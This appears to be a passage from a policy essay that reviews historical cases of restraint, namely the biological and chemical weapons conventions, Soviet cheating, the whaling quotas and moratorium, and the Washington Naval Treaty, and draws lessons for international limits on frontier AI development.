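A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto any action against themselves. No government used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation.

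### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme was doing badly in the late 1960s. One of its scientists later claimed that the military command had considered closing it. According to Zilinskas, the programme had probably declined because most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unimportant, and because decades of official hostility to genetics had left Soviet biology far behind. Between 1969 and 1971, however, the leadership decided to build a much larger programme that would use the new methods of genetic engineering.

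Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, did much to bring this about. He feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West, and he probably concluded that only a military argument would get it money quickly. He reportedly said that the party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs but would give "full support" to one weapon. Several scientists from the programme told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov was not interested in the weapons themselves. He still had to persuade the General Staff, which had the final say and believed that the overall balance of power heavily favoured the United States.

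In the late 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later told a congressional committee, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. Both statements can be true if the Soviet leaders already distrusted Nixon's announcement and would have gone ahead anyway.

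Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed medicines and vaccines. According to Leitenberg's testimony, the whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and three ministries. The Federation of American Scientists cites totals of roughly 35,000 to just over 40,000 for the programme's staff, while Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives 65,000, including support staff.

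### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980, but it could not prove this. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

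Meselson could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept notes and samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team concluded in 1994 that the laboratory had released the bacteria into the air.

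Defectors revealed the whole Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. After Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in 1991, but the programme continued. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to end and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention.

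Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials returned to claiming that the programme had been purely defensive. Since 2021 the American State Department has assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Zilinskas thought in 2016 that Putin's government might start developing a new generation of weapons. Nobody outside Russia can check whether it has, because the military laboratories are still closed to outsiders.

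These events support the fatalist's fear of secret defection. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on a forbidden weapon, and about seventeen years passed before a senior insider exposed the work. The United States had good reason to suspect a breach from 1979, but the Soviet Union faced no serious penalty. Even the first defector's evidence led only to private protests, while Western leaders were negotiating with Gorbachev about the end of the Cold War. In the repeated game, such leniency is enough to make an agreement fail.

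But the breach did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, so it could retaliate despite two decades of Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union also gave up much of the political value of its new arsenal by hiding it, since a government cannot deter or threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having.

### Inspectors in Iraq and the failed protocol

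Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. By then it had built biological weapons. UN inspectors arrived with wider powers than any arms treaty provides, and Iraq told them it had done only defensive research. The inspectors found records of imports far larger than Iraq's civilian laboratories could have needed. In July 1995, four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, fled to Jordan that August. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the destruction of the main factory, which Iraq had presented as a civilian plant.

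Inspectors can uncover a biological programme, even one with civilian cover, but in Iraq they needed extraordinary powers and several years to do it. They also could not prove that nothing was left.

Members of the convention began to negotiate a verification protocol in 1995 that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. This was the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. The talks stopped, and verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when the members set up a working group.

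CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include verification, scientific advice and help for members under attack. The group decides by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage overstates the progress on verification, because the draft proposes only another working group to discuss it. American delegates questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures, and Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions.

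Delegates also disagree about exports. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could contribute to weapons, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group's last five negotiating days are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

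### The ban on chemical weapons

Governments have accepted much stricter verification for chemical weapons.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About four people in Geneva | About 500 people in The Hague |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared weapons sites and many chemical plants |
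| Procedure for a suspected breach | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Inspection at short notice, though no member has ever requested one |

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified their destruction. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. It was the last stockpile that any member had declared.

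Some governments kept undeclared chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up, but the convention's investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for several further attacks. In March 2018 a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a nerve agent, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile was gone. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

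Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains why the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for monitoring and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield than biological ones, so they had more to lose if others cheated. The more useful a weapon is, the more governments care about verifying a ban, but the less willing they are to give the weapon up. Chemical weapons were useful enough for governments to insist on inspectors, but not so useful that the major powers refused to destroy them.

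### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Trager calls both conventions "an easier case for arms control", because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. He argues that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. Fatalists can go further and say that the ban on biological weapons proves almost nothing, since states were giving up weapons they did not want. In support of this view, the United States and Britain both abandoned their programmes before the convention existed, so crediting the convention with their decisions would be treaty selection bias.

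Critics of this view point to the size of the Soviet programme, arguing that a government does not employ tens of thousands of people on a weapon it thinks useless, even if some of its scientists had other motives. But the Soviet Union, which valued the weapon, kept building it, while the countries that stopped had decided they could do without it. This is what the fatalist's conditional claim would predict.

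Countries without nuclear weapons provide a better argument against the fatalist. A cheap means of mass killing might have been valuable to them, which is why American planners worried about it. CBW Events observes that biological weapons spread less widely over the past half-century than many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Trager also thinks the ban has probably reduced the impact of these weapons, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure what states would have built without it. Many states may never have wanted such weapons, and a few, like Iraq, built them despite the ban.

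The secrecy of the violators is evidence of a strong norm. According to Trager, only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. Hiding a programme makes it harder to recruit people and test weapons, and defectors can still reveal it. The convention is not the only source of this norm, since Voroshilov's colleagues were already embarrassed by his boast in 1938, when possession was legal. The norm also failed to prevent the largest biological weapons programme in history. It probably had more effect on undecided governments than on one that had already decided to pursue the weapons.

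Something like a race had taken place earlier, when the wartime Allies feared a German programme and the Soviet Union tried to match the American one. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree cited evidence of American progress and called for corresponding preparations. But by 1969 the United States saw no danger in falling behind, and after that the Soviet Union was competing with a programme that no longer existed. The convention therefore did not end a race between the two countries, though it may have made the American decision to end its programme harder to reverse. No later president is known to have restarted it.

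Governments can also change their minds about a weapon's usefulness after signing a treaty. Soviet leaders had been losing interest in biological weapons until genetic engineering seemed to offer better ones. Advances in biology could tempt other governments in the same way. At the August 2026 session, the working group's chair cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses that do not occur in nature.

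### Comparing AI with biological weapons

Nixon's decision was easy because his advisers thought that biological weapons added little to what the United States already had. A halt to frontier AI would be harder because many companies and governments expect AI to bring them great wealth and power. Parties to an AI agreement also could not wait seventeen years for a defector to expose a secret project if that project might give a rival a decisive advantage.

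AI shares the dual-use problem that made the convention hard to verify. Biopreparat did permitted and forbidden work in the same facilities, and a company could do the same in a data centre. People inside a secret project would know what it was for. The Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest that an AI agreement should give them a safe way to report a breach early.

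## The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. The ban took effect in the 1985/86 season and still stands. Whaling is the clearest example of a commercial race among the precedents that critics of fatalism cite, because fleets in the Antarctic competed every year to catch the most whales before a shared quota ran out. But that race ended long before 1982, after the fleets had killed most of the large whales.

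### Racing for a shared quota

Early in the twentieth century, manufacturers learned to turn whale oil into a solid fat for soap and margarine (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, *Modern Whaling*, 1997). Norwegian whalers already had steam-powered boats with harpoon cannons, which could kill large, fast species that earlier crews had left alone. The richest hunting grounds were around Antarctica. Factory ships let crews process whales at sea, and the annual catch of blue whales, the largest species, rose from about 6,000 around the First World War to nearly 30,000 in 1930–31, according to the website Resilience.

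Fifteen countries signed the whaling convention in December 1946. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, describes how the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set one catch limit each season for the whole Antarctic, counted in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or 6 sei whales, which were assumed to give similar amounts of oil. In the mid-1950s the limit was about 15,000 units.

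The convention prohibited the IWC from dividing this limit among countries, because its drafters did not want the established whaling nations to shut out newcomers. Every fleet could therefore hunt until the combined catch reached the limit, so a captain who held back left more whales for his rivals. IWC members called the resulting competition the "Whaling Olympics".

A simple model shows how wasteful a race for a shared quota can be. Suppose that n identical fleets compete for a quota worth V, and that each fleet's share of the catch equals its share of the total spending on boats and fuel. A fleet that spends x while the others together spend X makes a profit of Vx/(x + X) − x. It gains by spending more until VX/(x + X)² = 1. If all the fleets spend the same amount, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Five fleets would spend 80 per cent of the quota's value on the race,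 and twenty fleets 95 per cent, without catching any more whales. A cap on the total can therefore leave a race as intense as before unless the parties also divide that total among themselves.

In 1958 the five main whaling countries began negotiating national shares outside the IWC. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a time, and at one point the talks stalled over ten units that the Netherlands demanded. The five countries agreed on shares in 1962. The Dutch received 900 units, but their fleet caught only 457 the next season.

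Once each country had its own share of the catch limit, it had much less reason to hurry, so commercial rivals had negotiated an end to a race. The agreement did little for the whales, because the total limit was far too high. In 1962–63 the fleets caught about 12,800 units, well below the 15,000 allowed, so the limit was no longer restraining them.

### One species after another

When blue whales became scarce, the fleets turned mainly to fin whales and later sei whales. Scarcity often protects a hunted animal because searching for the last few costs more than they are worth, but a fleet covering its costs with fin whales could still kill any blue whale it came across. The IWC began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956 but did not adopt them for the Antarctic until 1972. By then, in the words of the biologist Sidney Holt, there were "hardly any 'BWUs' [blue whale units] left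 in the ocean".

From 1955 the IWC routinely set catch limits above those its scientists recommended. Governments that opposed cuts cited uncertainty in the estimates, and Dutch scientists rejected every assessment that showed a decline. Any member could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. The limit fell steeply only after independent experts assessed the stocks. It was 4,500 units in 1965–66 and 3,500 the next season. The number of Antarctic fleets fell from 21 in 1961–62 to nine under the shares agreed in 1966.

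*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. The biologist Phil Clapham writes that about two-thirds of them died in or near the Antarctic.

### Why destroying the stock could pay

The race explains only part of the destruction. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a single owner with no rivals might profit by killing every whale. Suppose the owner has 100,000 whales worth $10,000 each, and the population grows by 4 per cent a year. Killing only the annual increase brings in $40 million a year for ever. Killing them all at once brings in $1 billion, which earns $70 million a year if the owner invests it at 7 per cent. The science writer Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on IWC meetings, says that Clark's papers finally explained to him why whalers were destroying their own livelihood.

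More generally, suppose that a stock of x whales grows by rx(1 − x/K) a year, where K is the largest population the ocean can support and r is the growth rate when whales are few. Leaving one more whale alive adds r(1 − 2x/K) whales a year to that growth. Selling it and investing the money earns the interest rate, i. If catching whales costs nothing, the most profitable stock is the one at which the two returns are equal:

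x = (K/2)(1 − i/r).

At r = 5 per cent and i = 2 per cent, the owner keeps 30 per cent of the original population. If i is at least as high as r, the owner keeps none. Large whales breed slowly, so r is low.

In practice, catching whales costs money, and each one costs more to catch as they become rarer, so a hunt usually stops before the last whale is dead. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper et al., 1979) adds that when the net benefit is not simply proportional to the catch, extinction is optimal only if the stock is already small, even when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential. Stocks that whalers have already depleted are therefore most at risk.

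Clark's argument means that an agreement among whalers to stop racing would not necessarily have saved the whales. Five companies that cooperated perfectly could have killed all the whales at lower cost than if they had competed. Protecting the whales also required giving a say to someone who valued them alive.

### The hidden Soviet catch

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly broke its rules on a huge scale from 1948, as it later did with the ban on biological weapons. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that it killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report nearly 179,000 of them. Its Antarctic figures for 1946–86 show which species' catches it concealed.

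| Species | Reported catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed, possibly so that its reported catch would match the products it sold. Between 1959 and 1961 two of its fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left.

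Soviet planners set production targets without considering how many whales remained. Crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries, and planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. If a whaler or scientist asked about the illegal catches, a standard answer was that every other country cheated too and that some capitalist fleet would kill any whale the Soviets spared. Fatalists make the same argument about an AI race, and the Soviet Union, the largest known violator, was using it as an excuse.

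Other governments had reason to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. It doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take only 20 per cent of the total catch. Its crews also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, claiming to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Norwegian whalers and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960, but Norway did not raise it at the IWC because it feared that the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations.

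Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them until 1972, at one point insisting that observers on its ships come only from communist countries. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60 per cent of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were illegal catches.

The large-scale illegal catches ended once observers were on board, which suggests that verification worked reasonably well when governments finally allowed it. But Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships, and mutual inspection is of little use when both sides profit from the same breach. Some Japanese observers knew of continuing violations and went along with them, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

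The scale of the deception became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov disclosed it at a conference in November 1993 (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, 2011). Ivashchenko later found many of the industry's secret reports in Russian public archives.

### How the moratorium passed

By the 1970s vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil in most uses, and Britain, the Netherlands and Norway had stopped sending fleets to the Antarctic. Meanwhile, saving the whales had become one of the best-known environmental causes. A United Nations conference in 1972 called for a ten-year moratorium, which the IWC rejected. From 1975 Greenpeace activists steered small boats between Soviet harpoon guns and the whales.

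Any country could join the IWC, whether or not it hunted whales. Membership grew from about 15 in the early 1970s to nearly 40 in 1982, and many of the new members had no whaling industry and opposed whaling. In July 1982 the moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed 24 votes, three-quarters of those cast for or against.

Most of the governments that voted for the ban gave up nothing, so the vote was quite unlike a bargain in which each competitor stops only if the others do. The ban was also formally a pause, since the IWC was supposed to review the evidence by 1990 and consider new catch limits. But setting new limits would take three-quarters of the votes, as the ban had. This rule had once helped whaling countries block cuts, and it now helps their opponents keep the ban.

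Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections, which freed them from the ban. The United States then pressured them with its own laws, which let it halve a country's fishing rights in American waters and ban imports of its fish. This threat resembled the trade rules that protected the ozone agreement. Japan earned far more from fishing off Alaska than from whaling, and in 1984 it agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988. Its Antarctic catch fell from nearly 2,000 minke whales in 1986–87 to fewer than 300 the next season.

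This is the best evidence that the ban, when backed by a penalty, changed the behaviour of a country that wanted to continue whaling. But the United States soon reserved nearly all the fish in its waters for American boats, so it could no longer threaten to take away Japan's share. Later presidents criticised Norwegian and Icelandic whaling without imposing trade sanctions.

### Objections, permits and an exit

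The Soviet Union stopped whaling in 1987, though it never withdrew its objection. Three countries still hunt whales commercially. The 2026 figures below come from WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

| Country | Way around the ban | Resumed commercial whaling | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
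| Norway | Kept its 1982 objection | 1993 | Quota of 1,400 minke whales, most of it usually unused |
| Iceland | Left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation | 2006 | 80 fin whales killed by 9 September, out of a quota of 150 |
| Japan | Hunted under scientific permits, then left the IWC | 2019 | Limit of 412 whales, all in its own waters |

The convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan used these permits to kill thousands of whales after 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan left the IWC in 2019, resumed commercial hunting near its own coast and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. The moratorium also allows some indigenous peoples to hunt whales for their own needs.

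At the IWC's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed discussing the "sustainable use" of whales, which could have led to renewed commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the proposal was withdrawn on the last day. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. Asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan, its commissioner cited more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and said, "Is that wrong?", according to *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, by the campaign group OceanCare. Open membership, which helped opponents of whaling win the moratorium in 1982, also lets supporters of whaling recruit allies.

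Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently. If it passes, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially.

### Did the ban save the whales?

Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, suggest that economic forces did more than the moratorium to reduce whaling. Catches peaked in the early 1960s and were falling long before the ban. Whales had become expensive to find, and people bought fewer whale products as their incomes rose. On this view, whaling agreements contributed little to a decline already under way.

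Demand for whale meat is still weak. Japan consumed around 200,000 tonnes a year in the 1960s and now consumes roughly 5,000. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because whaling was not profitable enough, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Norway doesn't fill its quota. If these countries can barely sell what they catch, there might not be much more whaling today even without the moratorium.

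That comparison underrates the ban in two ways. Whalers were still taking several thousand minke whales a year from the Antarctic in the early 1980s, so some would probably have continued for a while without the ban. The ban, together with restrictions on international trade in whale products, may also have helped shrink the market. Demand is low today partly because most countries have sold no whale meat for forty years.

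Jennifer D. (2026) reports in *IWC70 Hobart 2026* that more than 45,000 whales have been killed since 1986. That would be about 1,100 a year, compared with an average of 29,000 a year over the twentieth century. The moratorium is therefore best described as a near-halt with exceptions for the countries that most wanted to keep whaling. It is also a clear example of treaty selection bias, since most of the countries it binds had no wish to hunt whales. But that bias does not explain Japan's retreat in the 1980s, which happened under threat.

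### When a halt comes after the damage

Whale populations have recovered unevenly since whalers stopped hunting them. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to a few hundred in the 1950s and now number about 25,000, close to their original level. Antarctic blue whales fell from roughly 239,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s. By 1998 they numbered about 2,300, still 1 per cent of their original level. In the eastern North Pacific, where Soviet whalers probably killed most of the remaining right whales, researchers estimated in 2011 that about 30 were left.

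The 1982 vote to halt whaling came late but was still worthwhile because no species of large whale had died out. If the damage had been irreversible, the vote would have achieved nothing. Whaling also left fewer whales to compete for each season, which drove fleets out of business and weakened the opposition to a ban. An AI race is unlikely to slow down in this way before something goes badly wrong, because advances in AI usually make further advances look more valuable. The history of the moratorium is therefore compatible with the fatalist's view that rivals don't stop while the prize is large.

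The Antarctic quotas are a more useful precedent for AI than the moratorium. They suggest that a limit on total computing power could start a scramble for shares unless governments divided the total among countries or companies. The dispute over observers also shows why inspections should begin before anyone has much to hide. Observers were practical because factory ships were large and few, which is partly true of large data centres too.

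AI lacks the political conditions that made the moratorium possible. Countries without whaling fleets could outvote those that had them, but the whaling convention let members exempt themselves from a decision by objecting to it. A similar clause in an AI treaty would release the leading developers from any limit they disliked. The United States could also threaten whaling countries with little harm to itself because it had given up commercial whaling in the early 1970s. It is a leading competitor in AI, so it would have to restrain its own companies before it could credibly demand the same of others.

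## Collections of restrained technologies

Critics of fatalism usually cite the same few famous cases, which may not be typical. Several researchers have gathered longer lists of technologies that people slowed, limited or gave up. These lists are good evidence against the view that technology advances along a fixed path. They answer the fatalist's narrower claim, that rivals won't give up a quick and overwhelming advantage, only if they include technologies that offered one.

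### Valuable technologies that people slowed

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she thinks are valuable but that have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and much medical research. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace says the list is guesswork, and she doesn't estimate what each technology would have been worth.

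She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that an enormously useful technology can still arrive late, though it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody was holding penicillin back.

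AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied a few cases in more depth. In its *Resisted technological temptations project*, the group studies when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive to pursue a technology. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then record how much value people gave up and why. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's three studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's table of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

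In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the shortfall to regulation that tightened until new plants were no longer profitable. It argues that the regulation also held back research abroad, since countries that build reactors still use designs from before 1970. One of China's newest reactors, an experimental molten salt reactor, is based on an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969.

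The proposed explanation is that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities and rarely moves elsewhere when regulation crushes it there. Copying is much easier because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. If this is right, governments would find it easier to stop the invention of a dangerous kind of AI than to stop its spread, the reverse of what happened with nuclear weapons. But frontier AI has centres in both the United States and China, so if regulation crushed one, the other would remain. Nuclear power also had substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues point out, and no government feared that a rival with more reactors would dominate it.

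Most of the evidence AI Impacts found is for pauses of about fifty years. Grace thinks people are too quick to treat any temporary delay as worthless.

### Restraint that nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, published a more varied list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of his cases are long delays. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and for centuries the English didn't build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others are projects that governments dropped:

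- The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.
- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never left the drawing board.

He also counts the many states that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned them.

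Only some of the cases in these collections count as restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle because they hadn't thought of it, and the Soviet officials who cancelled OGAS were not worried about its dangers.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because new weapons and broken treaties are more memorable than weapons that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record. Historians who find an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to finish it. Maas accepts that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others ended because of political infighting, and a few because of concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion.

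Collections of restrained technologies may undercount successes, because weapons that nobody built are easy to forget, but the size of the undercount is unknown. Failed attempts at restraint are also easy to forget, such as proposed weapons bans that no government took seriously. The forgotten technologies probably include few that promised an overwhelming advantage, because those would have attracted attention at the time.

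Maas himself is cautious about applying this record to AI. He lists features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back:

- Development was long, its payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way.
- A single institution controlled the technology.
- The public disliked it.

He judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first is still missing, because developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next. Public opinion may be more favourable to restraint than he thought. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI development.

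### Why some weapons bans hold

A list of successes can't show how often restraint fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more useful here because it also covers failed attempts. It reviews attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present and counts an attempt as successful if states changed their behaviour, with or without a treaty.

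Scharre and Lamberth start from two earlier studies of the same question, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.

| | Makes control easier | Makes control harder |
|---|---|---|
| Watts | Wounds that military hospitals can't treat by their usual methods; public notoriety | Effectiveness; wide deployment |
| Crootof | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects; a narrow and clear ban; an earlier treaty to build on; public campaigns; support from enough states, including those that make the weapon | Proven military usefulness; being the only means to some goal |

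Watts adds two factors with no consistent effect, a weapon's novelty and its potential to upset the existing order. States have regulated some new weapons and resisted regulating others. Powerful states often try to control disruptive weapons, but they rarely succeed. Both scholars treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

CNAS combines these factors into two questions, whether states want control and whether control is practical. Whether they want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Practical control requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, rules that armies can obey in battle, a way to check whether others are complying, and preferably few parties.

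Limits on submarine warfare failed because obeying them was impractical. Rules agreed in the 1930s required a submarine to make sure a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship. But submarines have little room for passengers and are vulnerable on the surface, so a captain who obeyed gave up most of his advantage. Both sides abandoned the rules in the Second World War. Restraint in bombing cities also broke down. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would retaliate in kind. Britain did retaliate in kind after German bombers hit central London by mistake one night.

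Complete bans have lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. A ban such as "no gas" is easy to understand and leaves no room for gradual expansion. But many completely banned weapons were not very useful. For example, the ban on permanently blinding lasers still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies lost little by accepting it.

In their CNAS report, Scharre and Lamberth concede that most successes involve weapons of limited value, but they treat gas as a partial exception. The threat of gas alone forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it hard for them to breathe, see and aim. Most states have still refrained from using it because of the suffering it causes and because the enemy could respond in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime and that a treaty's legal status makes little or no difference. This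 fits the repeated game, but it is less reassuring for AI if a breach could bring a decisive advantage.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a general ban on military AI impractical, comparing it to governments in the late nineteenth century agreeing on "no industrialization". They see limits on particular military uses as more promising. Their factors fit the historical cases well, but this is not an independent test because they derived the factors partly from those cases.

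### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the best example of rivals limiting a real race. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships, which were then the main measure of naval power. These three countries, France and Italy signed the treaty mainly to avoid the cost of a race. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers.

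| Country | Limit (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed to build none for ten years. They also scrapped many existing and half-built ships. The United States gave up the chance to outbuild everyone, which it could have afforded better than the others. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

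The parties divided the total among countries, which avoided the scramble that ruined the early Antarctic whaling quotas. The treaty had no inspectors, and CNAS suggests that the negotiators may have expected each country to observe the others' shipyards by its own means. A battleship took years to build and was impossible to hide, so a country that cheated was unlikely to gain a decisive lead in secret.

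Naval competition moved to ships that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited less strictly than battleships. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built cruisers up to the maximum size until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for the three largest fleets. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, as the 1922 treaty allowed. Carriers mattered more than battleships when the two countries went to war in 1941.

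Some parties broke the limits, for instance by building cruisers heavier than they admitted. Japan increasingly resented its lower share and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice. The treaty therefore ended for everyone on 31 December 1936. Japan then built two battleships almost twice the old maximum size.

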